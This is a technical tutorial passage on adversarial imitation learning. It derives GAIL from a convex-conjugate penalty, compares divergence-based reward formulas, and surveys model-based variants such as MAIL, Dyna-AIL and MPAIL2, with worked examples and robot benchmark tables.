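Two extreme penalties give familiar methods. If $\psi$ is constant, scaling up the reward magnifies any difference in visits without limit, so the conjugate is infinite unless the visits match exactly. If $\psi$ is zero for rewards in some class and infinite outside it, the conjugate is the expert's largest lead within that class, which is the objective of the older methods with linear rewards. Exact matching is impractical with finitely many recordings, and a narrow class can miss important differences. Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows complicated rewards but adapts to the data.

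### The penalty that produces a classifier

Their penalty requires every reward to be positive and averages over the expert's visits:

$$\psi_{\text{GA}}(r)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)-\log\big(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\big)\Big].$$

It grows without limit as the reward for one of the expert's own pairs approaches zero. When we put it into the conjugate, the terms $\rho_E r$ cancel and each pair contributes $\rho_E\log(1-e^{-r})-\rho_\pi r$. Now write $D=1-e^{-r}$, which lies between 0 and 1, so that $r=-\log(1-D)$:

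$$\psi_{\text{GA}}^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)=\max_D\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_E(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is the standard training objective of a classifier, with $D(s,a)$ as the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. (In the 2016 paper, $D$ is the probability that it came from the learner.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the best discriminator,

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

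If we rescale the visits to add up to 1 and substitute $D^*$, the maximum is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\rho_E\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\rho_E+\rho_\pi}{2}\Big)+D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\rho_\pi\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\rho_E+\rho_\pi}{2}\Big).$$

It is zero only when the visits match, and it reaches its maximum, $2\log2\approx1.39$, when the expert and learner have no pairs in common. Some authors halve it.

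For the courier and the untrained learner, the best discriminator outputs $0.75/1.25=0.60$ on route A and $0.25/0.75\approx0.33$ on route B, and the divergence is 0.068. The table shows how the discriminator and the reward $-\log(1-D)$ change with the learner's behaviour.

| Learner's share of A | $D$ on A | $D$ on B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
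| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The reward favours route A when the learner takes it less than 75% of the time, and route B when the learner takes A more often than that. At a perfect match, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so both routes earn the same reward and there is no learning signal. Maximum entropy ended with a reward of 1.10 for route A, but GAIL's final reward no longer reflects the courier's preference, so a new learner trained on that reward alone would not learn to prefer either route.

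### One round of training

In practice the policy and the discriminator are both neural networks, and each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, raising $\log D$ on the expert's pairs and $\log(1-D)$ on the learner's.
3. Compute the reward $-\log(1-D)$ for each of the learner's pairs, add up the rewards that followed each action, and change the policy to make the better actions more likely.

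The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces data such as images and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN's generator can learn by backpropagation through the discriminator. An imitation learner without a dynamics model can't backpropagate through the effect of its actions on later states, so it has to use reinforcement learning.

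Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. Without such a limit, the learner could swing back and forth between the two routes, as the exact learner did earlier.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true reward. Each recorded trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns for the smallest datasets in six of the tasks.

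| Task | Recorded trajectories | Cloning | Matching linear features | GAIL | Expert | GAIL's environment samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 | 25 million |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 | 25 million |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 75 million |
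| Reacher | 4 | −11 | not reported | −67 | −4 | 10 million |

GAIL needed very little expert data for locomotion. But on Reacher, where a simple arm moves to a target, cloning did much better with four trajectories, and GAIL's average was below the −43 of a random policy. The comparison also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual set-up keeps only every twentieth step of each trajectory to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets full trajectories.

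GAIL needed little expert data but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon report that it used about as many environment samples as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. They expected model-free imitation to generally need more interaction than model-based methods.

### The link to guided cost learning

Guided cost learning also alternates between improving a policy and updating a reward from rollouts, but it keeps a meaningful reward at the end. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that it is a GAN with a special discriminator. We know the probability $q(\tau)$ that the learner produces a trajectory, so the discriminator does not have to learn it. It only needs a model of the expert's trajectories, for which they use the maximum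 entropy formula:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}/Z}{e^{r(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)},\qquad \log\frac{D(\tau)}{1-D(\tau)}=r(\tau)-\log Z-\log q(\tau).$$

The second formula gives the discriminator's logit, the number that a classifier converts to a probability. The only difference from an ordinary classifier is that we subtract $\log q(\tau)$ when computing the logit.

Finn and colleagues prove that the value of $Z$ that minimises the classification loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, and that the gradient for the reward is then the same as in guided cost learning. Their version estimates the demonstrations' probabilities from the current reward model instead of a fitted Gaussian. If the learner minimises the average of $\log(1-D)-\log D = \log q(\tau)-r(\tau)+\log Z$, it maximises reward plus entropy, as before.

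The best reward no longer depends on the learner. For the courier, it satisfies $e^{r}/Z=0.75$ on A and $0.25$ on B, so A's reward exceeds B's by $\log3\approx1.10$ whatever the learner does. When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator still outputs 0.5 everywhere, but only because $\log q$ cancels the reward. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence may make training more stable. A later method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds on the same construction and is designed to recover the expert's reward.

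An energy-based model gives each item $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. The maximum entropy model of trajectories is a special case in which the energy is minus the reward. The same discriminator could therefore train energy-based models for tasks other than imitation, as long as we can compute the generator's probabilities.

If we can compute the generator's probabilities, we could also train it directly by maximum likelihood, which for a policy is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that this can be worse than adversarial training when the policy is too simple to reproduce everything the expert does. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A policy limited to a single bell curve of steering angles gets the highest likelihood by centring the curve on the obstacle.

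### Other ways to measure the difference

The choice of divergence decides which mistakes matter most. An $f$-divergence has the form

$$D_f(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The best discriminator's logit, $\ell=\log D-\log(1-D)$, is exactly $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, so a classifier supplies the ratio and a formula turns it into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat these as two separate design problems. The table applies four formulas to the two routes when the learner takes each half the time.

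| Reward | Divergence | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, from GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| $\ell$, from AIRL | Reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E)$ | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| $\log D$ | No common name | −0.51 | −1.10 |
| $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_E\|\rho_\pi)$ | −0.61 | 0.35 |

Reverse KL penalises the learner heavily for doing things the expert never does, and much less for omitting some of what the expert does. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) recommends it when the expert has several good ways of doing a task. The paper shows that cloning and GAIL often interpolate between these ways, like the driver who steers at the obstacle, whereas reverse KL favours choosing one. The learner's objective in the special GAN above is also a reverse KL divergence, but it compares distributions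 over whole trajectories.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, used the forward KL reward to test why adversarial methods beat cloning. Cloning minimises a forward KL divergence between the expert's actions and the learner's, on the expert's states only. Adversarial methods usually minimise a different divergence and also match the states visited. The experiments suggested that matching the states was the main reason they did better.

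With the forward KL reward in the last row of the table, a policy step would push the learner towards B, which it already takes too often. The reward's average over the learner's visits equals minus the divergence, but the step treats the reward as fixed and ignores how the ratios change with the policy. The rewards for Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL do not have this problem.

Another concern is that if a divergence has no upper limit, neither does its best reward. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a source of instability. It compares the expert with an equal mixture of expert and learner, using the chi-squared divergence, a squared measure of relative difference. The best reward is then proportional to $(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, which equals $2D^*-1$ and always lies between −1 and 1.

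We can also avoid ratios by minimising the expert's largest lead under any reward in a class $\mathcal F$, as the older game-theoretic methods do. This largest lead is called an integral probability metric. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the version that allows every reward between 0 and 1. For the courier, the reward that maximises the lead is 1 on A and 0 on B while the learner takes A too rarely, and switches to 0 on A and 1 on B as soon as the learner takes A too often. The reward doesn't shrink as the learner gets closer to matching the expert.

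If $\mathcal F$ instead contains rewards that change only gradually from one state to the next, the metric is the Wasserstein distance, which helps when the learner is far from the expert. Suppose the expert always drives in the middle of the road, and compare a learner that always drives one metre to the side with one that always drives two metres to the side. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum in both cases because the learner's positions never overlap with the expert's, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it falls as the learner gets closer. Many implementations of GAIL use a related method, the gradient penalty, which penalizes steep changes in the discriminator's output.

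### When the expert's actions are missing

A video of a person walking shows a sequence of states but not the signals to the muscles. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted GAIL to such recordings. Their method, GAIfO, gives the discriminator pairs of consecutive states, $(s,s')$, in place of states and actions. The learner then matches the frequencies of state transitions:

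$$\rho_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a).$$

The conjugate result still holds, with rewards that depend on $s$ and $s'$. The formula contains the dynamics, but the algorithm never evaluates the formula and only records which transitions occur.

Matching the states alone would not be enough. The careful and contrary plant owners find the soil moist equally often, but only the careful owner's soil ever goes from dry to moist. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a similar example, a cooperative game in which two policies visit all three states equally often but one earns an average of 2/3 per step and the other −1. Matching transitions also misses some differences. If an owner could use tap water or expensive bottled water with the same effect on the soil, GAIfO could not tell which one the owner used. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they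 want the learner to have the same effect on the world, even if it takes different actions.

In simulated balancing and walking tasks, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, which also uses the expert's actions. It usually beat methods that first infer the missing actions or that reward the learner for matching a recording at each time step. With camera images as input, it did not reach the expert's level. But it matched a policy trained from images with TRPO on the true reward, so the shortfall probably came from the images rather than from imitation.

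### Reusing old rollouts

GAIL discards its rollouts after each round. Kostrikov and colleagues keep them, which cuts the number of environment samples by a factor of ten on average. Their method, discriminator-actor-critic, stores every transition in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy on random batches from it. The policy step uses an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that earlier policies took. Each time a transition is sampled, the latest discriminator recomputes its reward, so the rewards stay current.

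The buffer mixes visits from all past policies, so in principle each transition needs an importance weight to represent the current one. Kostrikov and colleagues found these weights hard to estimate, left them out and still got good results. However, leaving them out changes the objective. Suppose half the buffer comes from an earlier policy that took route A half the time, and the other half from the current policy, which already matches the courier's 75%. The buffer's share of A is then 62.5%, so the best discriminator outputs 0.55 on A and 0.40 on B. The reward still favours A, and the learner overshoots 75%. As the buffer fills with newer data, its average share can approach the courier's, but this does not guarantee that the latest policy matches.

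### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that some of GAIL's success depended little on the expert. Many tasks can end early, for example when a walking robot falls, and implementations implicitly assign zero reward to every step after that. GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so the learner gains by keeping the episode going. The alternative $\log D$ is always negative, so it encourages the learner to end the episode quickly.

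One test on Hopper, a one-legged robot that must not fall over, used a constant output of 0.5 in place of the discriminator. Every step then earned the same reward, so the learner had no information from the expert, but it still reached about a third of the expert's return and outperformed cloning. Episodes of Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid end when the robot falls, so this bias may have inflated GAIL's original results there. HalfCheetah has episodes of fixed length, so its result is better evidence that imitation itself works.

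When the expert finishes quickly, a positive reward does harm. Suppose an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2 and 2/3 for the move to the goal, which earn 0.69 and 1.10. The move back earns nothing because the expert never makes it. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's path collects 1.78 and the loop collects 2.44, so the learner does better by going round in circles. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the rewards as base-10 logarithms, which does not affect the comparison.)

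Discriminator-actor-critic corrects this by adding an explicit "absorbing" state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. This state appears in both the expert's and the learner's data, and the discriminator assigns it a reward like any other. If the expert finishes early and the learner does not, being finished becomes valuable. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, GAIL's reward failed completely without this change, even with 600 human demonstrations, while discriminator-actor-critic learned the task quickly.

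### Which details matter

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find which design choices matter. They randomly varied more than 50 settings, including the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the discriminator's design, on ten control tasks with 11 demonstrations each. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which approximates its performance after modest tuning of the other settings.

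The results confirmed the bias at episode ends. Without absorbing states, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than other rewards in tasks where longer episodes were better, but this advantage disappeared with absorbing states. Off-policy algorithms needed far fewer samples. The forward KL reward performed much worse than the others, which Orsini and colleagues attribute to its exponential term. The choice of how to rescale the observations often mattered more than the reward formula or the learning algorithm.

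The discriminator worked best with one hidden layer. It needed explicit regularisation only on the harder tasks, where standard dropout and weight decay did nearly as well as techniques designed for adversarial training. Without such regularisation, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

Some conclusions changed with human demonstrations. With demonstrations from another algorithm, AIRL's reward worked best and giving the discriminator the expert's actions usually helped. With recordings of people opening a door and hammering a nail, $-\log(1-D)$ worked better, and so did leaving out the actions. Orsini and colleagues suspect that people's behaviour is impossible to match exactly in these tasks, because the recordings vary in length and the learner's episodes do not. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite for every mismatch, whereas reverse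 KL can be infinite. Two tasks are weak evidence for that explanation, but they do cast doubt on benchmarks that use only artificial experts.

The whole study ranks settings by the true reward, so someone who needs imitation because no reward exists cannot tune a method this way.

### Keeping the discriminator useful

The discriminator can fail by being too confident. If it assigns a probability of 0.9999 that one of the learner's poor transitions came from the expert, GAIL's reward jumps to 9.2, compared with 0.69 when the learner matches the expert perfectly. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2025 survey, describes such spikes as common early in training and recommends rewards with an upper limit. An undertrained discriminator is weak and gives a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*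 (2025), which trains language models to reason, therefore combines clipped rewards with a replay buffer and several discriminator steps per policy step. For image generation, *FAIL* (2026) trains the discriminator alone at first and mixes expert examples into the policy's batches.

Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy to save samples barely helped, because the policy quickly got worse once adversarial training began. Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up GAIL considerably. Xu and colleagues explain the result with a bound on the learner's loss that has one term for the initial policy's error and another for the initial reward's error. Cloning reduces the first term, but the reward is still random, so the first updates train a good policy on a meaningless signal.

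They solve this by taking an initial reward from the cloned policy as well. If the expert is soft-optimal, the soft value iteration formulas give

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]-V(s).$$

The logarithm of the expert's policy is thus the true reward plus a difference of values. Over a whole trajectory, these differences cancel on average except for the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Comparisons between policies are therefore the same under $\log\pi_E$ as under the true reward, and cloning provides an estimate of $\log\pi_E$ without extra computation. For the courier, cloning gives $\log0.75$ on A and $\log0.25$ on B, which again differ by 1.10. Under mild assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove a better bound with pretraining than without it, and their method outperformed existing adversarial methods in experiments.

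Chirra and colleagues searched automatically for a better reward formula. A language model combined and modified existing formulas, written as code, and the search kept those whose resulting policies were closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance. The search ran on only one small arcade game, but the winning formula beat the standard ones on other games and on simulated robots, and it worked with a policy optimiser that the search had not used. The formula doesn't correspond to any known divergence, so it has no convergence guarantee.

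However, training can be stable even when imitation fails. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applied GAIL to Klask, a table game in which players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%. Guessing gives 0.69 and 50%, so the visits seemed to match almost perfectly, but the learner played badly. Probing the discriminator showed that its output fell steadily with the peg's distance from the ball. It had learned that experts stay near the ball, but it received only one moment at a time and could not use how the play unfolded. An output near 0.5 can therefore mean either that the learner matches the expert or that the discriminator cannot detect the difference.

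## Learning a dynamics model during training

GAIL learned to walk from four recordings, but it needed 25 million steps of practice in a simulator. A robot taking ten actions a second would need 29 days to collect that many. A dynamics model fitted to the learner's own steps can replace some of this practice by carrying the discriminator's gradient back to the policy, supplying extra rollouts, or letting a planner compare actions before the robot acts.

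### Passing the discriminator's gradient through a model

Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from what a discriminator measures. If $d(s)$ is how often an agent visits a state, rescaled to add up to 1, the odds that a pair came from the expert are

$$\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}=\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\cdot\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}.$$

The learner controls its action directly, but it can change how often it visits a state only through earlier actions. To compute that effect, we need to know how actions change later states.

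Their method, MAIL, trains a neural network $f$ to predict the next state, $s'=f(s,a)$. It also writes the policy's random action as $a=\mu_\theta(s)+\xi\,\sigma_\theta(s)$, where $\xi$ is normally distributed noise, so that the action is a smooth function of the policy's parameters $\theta$. Let $J$ be the discounted sum of the discriminator's outputs from the current step to the end of the trajectory, and $J'$ the same sum from the next step. With subscripts for derivatives, let $g=D_a+\gamma J'_{s'}f_a$ be the full effect of an action. The first term is its effect on the current output, and the second is its effect on later outputs through the next state. The chain rule then gives

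$$J_\theta=g\,\pi_\theta+\gamma J'_\theta,\qquad J_s=g\,\pi_s+D_s+\gamma J'_{s'}f_s.$$

The algorithm sets $J_\theta$ and $J_s$ to zero at the end of the trajectory and works backwards to the first step. (The printed pseudocode has $\pi_\theta$ in one place where the derivation has $\pi_s$.)

Suppose a car is one metre to the right of the expert's usual position, and the discriminator's output depends only on position. Steering doesn't change the current position, so $D_a$ is zero. All of the useful signal is in $J'_{s'}f_a$, which combines how steering moves the car with how that movement changes the discriminator's later outputs.

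MAIL still runs its policy in the real environment every round and computes the gradient along the real trajectory. *Dyna-AIL* (Saxena, Sivanandan and Mathur, 2019) explains how a 2017 version of the method does this. That version writes the observed next state as the model's prediction plus a correction, and treats the correction as a constant when differentiating. The correction removes errors in the predicted state, such as a position that is always 10 cm too far left, but not errors in the model's derivatives. If the true derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is 1 and the model's is 1.05, the computed derivative over 50 steps is $1.05^{50}\approx11.5$ times the true value.

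Baram and colleagues tested MAIL on two simulated walking tasks. With four recorded trajectories, it scored 3,670 on Hopper and 6,916 on Walker, against 3,614 and 4,878 for GAIL. However, they took GAIL's scores from Ho and Ermon, whose trajectories contained about 50 state-action pairs each. They describe their own trajectories as 1,000 steps long, so MAIL may have had about 20 times as much expert data. They also say that MAIL needs relatively few interactions with the environment, but they report only final scores.

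The forward model has to learn from data that changes with the policy. Baram and colleagues tried starting all the networks from the expert's data and restarting the learning rate several times during training, with little success. Baram and Mannor (2019) later wrote in *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* that learning an accurate forward model is often extremely challenging, and that its errors can bias the gradient enough to threaten convergence. The method they propose there uses an ordinary policy gradient.

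### Training on imagined rollouts

A model can also produce whole rollouts. *World Models* (2026), a survey, traces this idea to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, which mixes real experience with transitions from a learned model. Saxena and colleagues applied it to adversarial imitation. Each round of Dyna-AIL has four steps:

1. Run the policy in the real environment and store the transitions.
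2. Update the discriminator and the policy on these real trajectories.
3. Train the forward model to predict the change in state, $s'-s$.
4. Run the policy inside the model and update it again, with the discriminator supplying the reward.

Dyna-AIL needed fewer real trajectories than the 2017 version of MAIL on a pole-balancing task, Hopper and HalfCheetah, but its results on Hopper varied a lot between runs. Saxena and colleagues compared imagined rollouts of 5, 10 and 50 steps. All three lengths worked reliably on HalfCheetah, while the 50-step rollouts gave the most variable results on Hopper. They attribute this to model error and describe Hopper as having the larger state space, but its state has 11 numbers and HalfCheetah's has 17. A more likely reason is that Hopper can fall over, so a small prediction error can change whether it stays upright. Limiting the size of each policy update,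 as GAIL does, also reduced the variance.

Predicting every pixel of a camera image would be wasteful. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) introduces V-MAIL, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns the dynamics of those numbers. The discriminator compares the expert's latent states with those in imagined rollouts. V-MAIL matched the expert on most tasks with little environment interaction. Because the dynamics don't depend on the task, it could also learn a new task from new demonstrations without further interaction.

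It is unclear how much of this success came from the model and how much from the compression. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) tests a model-free method that also works on latent states. On a simulated cup-catching task, it scored 962 to V-MAIL's 939, and reached 75% of the expert's performance in 31% of the computing time V-MAIL needed. For a robot, though, practice is usually scarcer than computing time. Behavioural cloning scored 971, so the task was too easy to show which method is better.

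### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a model's distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Let $\delta_t$ be the total variation distance between the model's and the environment's state distributions after $t$ steps of the same policy. *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) derives the key inequality:

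$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t+\varepsilon.$$

The states can differ at step $t+1$ because they already differed at step $t$, or because the model has just made a new error. Both start from the same state distribution, so $\delta_t\le t\varepsilon$. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) adds these gaps over a trajectory to bound the error in the return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ steps,

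$$\big|J_{\text{model}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=50$, this is 12.25 out of a maximum return of 50. A learner whose imagined visits exactly match the expert's could still earn 12.25 less than the expert in the real environment.

Errors can come close to this bound. Suppose a walking robot has a 1% chance of falling at each time step and can't get up, but its model leaves out falls. If the reward is 1 for each time step the robot is upright, the model predicts a return of 50 over 50 time steps. The true expected return is $\sum_{t=0}^{49}0.99^t\approx39.5$, so the prediction is about 10.5 too high.

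Shorter rollouts accumulate less error. If each imagined rollout starts from a stored real state and lasts five steps, its error is at most $0.01\times(0+1+2+3+4)=0.1$, and ten of them cover 50 steps with a total error of at most 1. But the stored states come from earlier policies, and the current policy may visit different states, where the model may be less accurate. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) points out that supervised training controls a model's error on data from earlier policies, while the simplest bound depends on the error under the new policy.

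Very short rollouts also make the learner short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that in the extreme case the learner considers only the immediate reward. Many methods therefore add a value function, which estimates the reward after the last imagined step.

### Learning a reward by differentiating through a planner

The methods described so far update the reward by comparing expert and learner data, without calculating how a new reward would change the learner's behaviour. In *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020) use a dynamics model to calculate this change. They train the model beforehand and keep it fixed, so their method shows how a model can help update the reward, but not how to learn the model during training.

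A neural network first reduces each camera image to a few keypoints, which are image positions that tend to follow the moving object. The dynamics model predicts how the robot's actions move them. The reward is minus a weighted sum of squared distances between the keypoints and their positions at the end of the demonstration, and the algorithm learns the weights $\psi$. In each round, the planner changes its action sequence $u$ to increase the predicted reward:

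$$u_{\text{new}}=u+\alpha\,\nabla_u R_\psi\big(\hat\tau(u)\big).$$

Here $\hat\tau(u)$ is the predicted trajectory and $\alpha$ is a step size. The algorithm then predicts the trajectory $u_{\text{new}}$ would produce, computes its squared distance from the demonstration at each time step, and differentiates that distance with respect to $\psi$ through both the dynamics model and the planner's update.

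Suppose an object is at position 0, the demonstration ends at 1, and an action $u$ moves the object by $u$. The reward is $-\psi(u-1)^2$, and the planner takes one gradient step from $u=0$ with step size $\alpha=0.1$. This gives $u_{\text{new}}=0.2\psi$, so the squared distance from the demonstration is $(1-0.2\psi)^2$, which is zero at $\psi=5$. With $\alpha=0.05$, it would be zero at $\psi=10$. The learned weight depends on the planner's step size, so it doesn't measure how much the demonstrator cared about the goal.

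Das and colleagues tested the method on a Kuka robot arm. From one video of a person placing a bottle on a shelf, the method learned to emphasise horizontal distance in the first half of the motion and vertical distance in the second. The table gives the mean squared distance from the goal keypoints after the robot carried out its plan.

| Reward | Start similar to the demonstrator's | Start closer to the goal |
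|---|---|---|
| Learned, constant weights | 41.0 | 3.6 |
| Learned, separate weights for each time step | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Learned, weights varying smoothly over time | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Default, all weights equal to 1 | 27.0 | 15.8 |

In other tests, a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternated between good and bad solutions, while the new method converged. Das and colleagues admit that the older algorithm would have done better if they had tuned the planner's step size to that algorithm's smaller weights. The default reward used the same untuned step size, so part of the improvement in the table may come from the size of the weights rather than their pattern.

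Learning the dynamics model was one of the main difficulties. Random arm movements did not provide enough data for the bottle task, so Das and colleagues added data from controllers that could already roughly do it.

### Replacing the policy with a planner

A planner can also take the place of the policy. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, keep GAIL's discriminator but choose each action by planning with the current reward. Their method, MPAIL, uses a planner known as model predictive path integral control (MPPI). At every time step it works as follows:

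1. Sample 512 action sequences, each ten steps long, around the previous plan.
2. Predict the trajectory that each sequence would produce.
3. Add up the discriminator's rewards along it, plus a learned value for its last state.
4. Average the sequences with weights proportional to $e^{\text{return}/\lambda}$, where a smaller $\lambda$ favours the best ones more strongly.
5. Repeat from the new average, five times in all, then take the first action and plan again.

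MPAIL uses the discriminator's logit as the reward. As in GAIfO, the discriminator classifies pairs of consecutive states, so MPAIL matches the frequencies of state transitions and needs no expert actions.

In the main experiment, a small car learned to follow a track from one real recording. Training took place in simulation with a simple model of the car, given in advance, that ignored slipping and suspension. Over each method's best five laps, GAIL's policy strayed from the expert's path by 0.56 m on average. Planning with GAIL's finished reward reduced this to 0.37 m, and planning during training as well reduced it to 0.17 m. Planning therefore seems to help both in using a reward and in learning it.

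Han and colleagues also tried learning the dynamics model during training. On a pole-balancing task, this version needed more exploration but reached a comparable score. In a simulated driving task, they trained the car from starting points within a metre of the origin, then tested it from up to 20 metres away in each direction. The version with a learned model reached the goal more often than policies trained by GAIL or behavioural cloning, but it took longer routes than the version with the given model.

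### MPAIL2 and its five networks

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to real robot arms that learn from camera images. The extended method, MPAIL2, starts with untrained networks and a few demonstrations that don't include actions. It uses no simulator and no reward from a person.

An encoder turns each observation $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$ of 512 numbers, and the dynamics model predicts the next one, $\hat z_{t+1}=f(z_t,a_t)$. The two networks train together on the robot's own experience by minimising the prediction error over seven steps:

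$$\sum_{k}\rho^{k}\,\big\|\hat z_{t+k}-z_{t+k}\big\|^2 .$$

The factor $\rho=0.95$ gives later predictions slightly less weight. An encoder that mapped every image to the same point would reduce the error to zero. To discourage this solution, the algorithm treats the targets $z_{t+k}$ as constants when it differentiates. Training the model requires the robot's actions but not the expert's. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that many model-based methods that don't use expert actions still need actions from another source to learn the dynamics.

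The reward network scores pairs of consecutive latent states. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[r(z,z')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}\big[r(z,z')\big]-\beta\cdot\text{(gradient penalty)},$$

which approximates the Wasserstein distance between the expert's transitions and the learner's. The buffer contains everything the robot has done so far, so the comparison is with the average of all past behaviour, as in discriminator-actor-critic. Han and colleagues want this breadth because the planner has to score many states that the robot rarely visits.

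A value network $Q(z,a)$ estimates future reward. The policy network proposes seven actions at once and trains on a mixture of the value network's estimate and the return of an imagined rollout. The value estimate has 95% of the weight, so policy training makes little direct use of the dynamics model's predictions.

The planner uses them much more. It is again MPPI, with 512 sequences of seven actions, about 5% of them from the policy. For each sequence, it adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the final state:

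$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\gamma^k\,r(\hat z_{t+k},\hat z_{t+k+1})+\gamma^7Q(\hat z_{t+7},a_{t+7}).$$

It averages the 64 best sequences, repeats the search five times and then acts. At about ten actions a second, the robot plans roughly 0.7 seconds ahead and relies on the value network for everything later.

### Results on real robots

Han and colleagues trained each method three times per task and evaluated it on 50 trials. The robots had 10 demonstrations of pushing a block, 10 of picking up a block and placing it past a line, and 15 of putting a mug on a plate. A person reset the objects between episodes. The table gives success rates in percent. Every column except the second shows the rate for the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the networks).

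| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | No planner | No planner or model | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100 | 62 | 64 | 0 | 94 |
| Pick and place | 82 | 68 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Mug on a plate | 55 | 35 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| Push a block, outside camera only | 63 | 59 | 29 | 0 | 26 |

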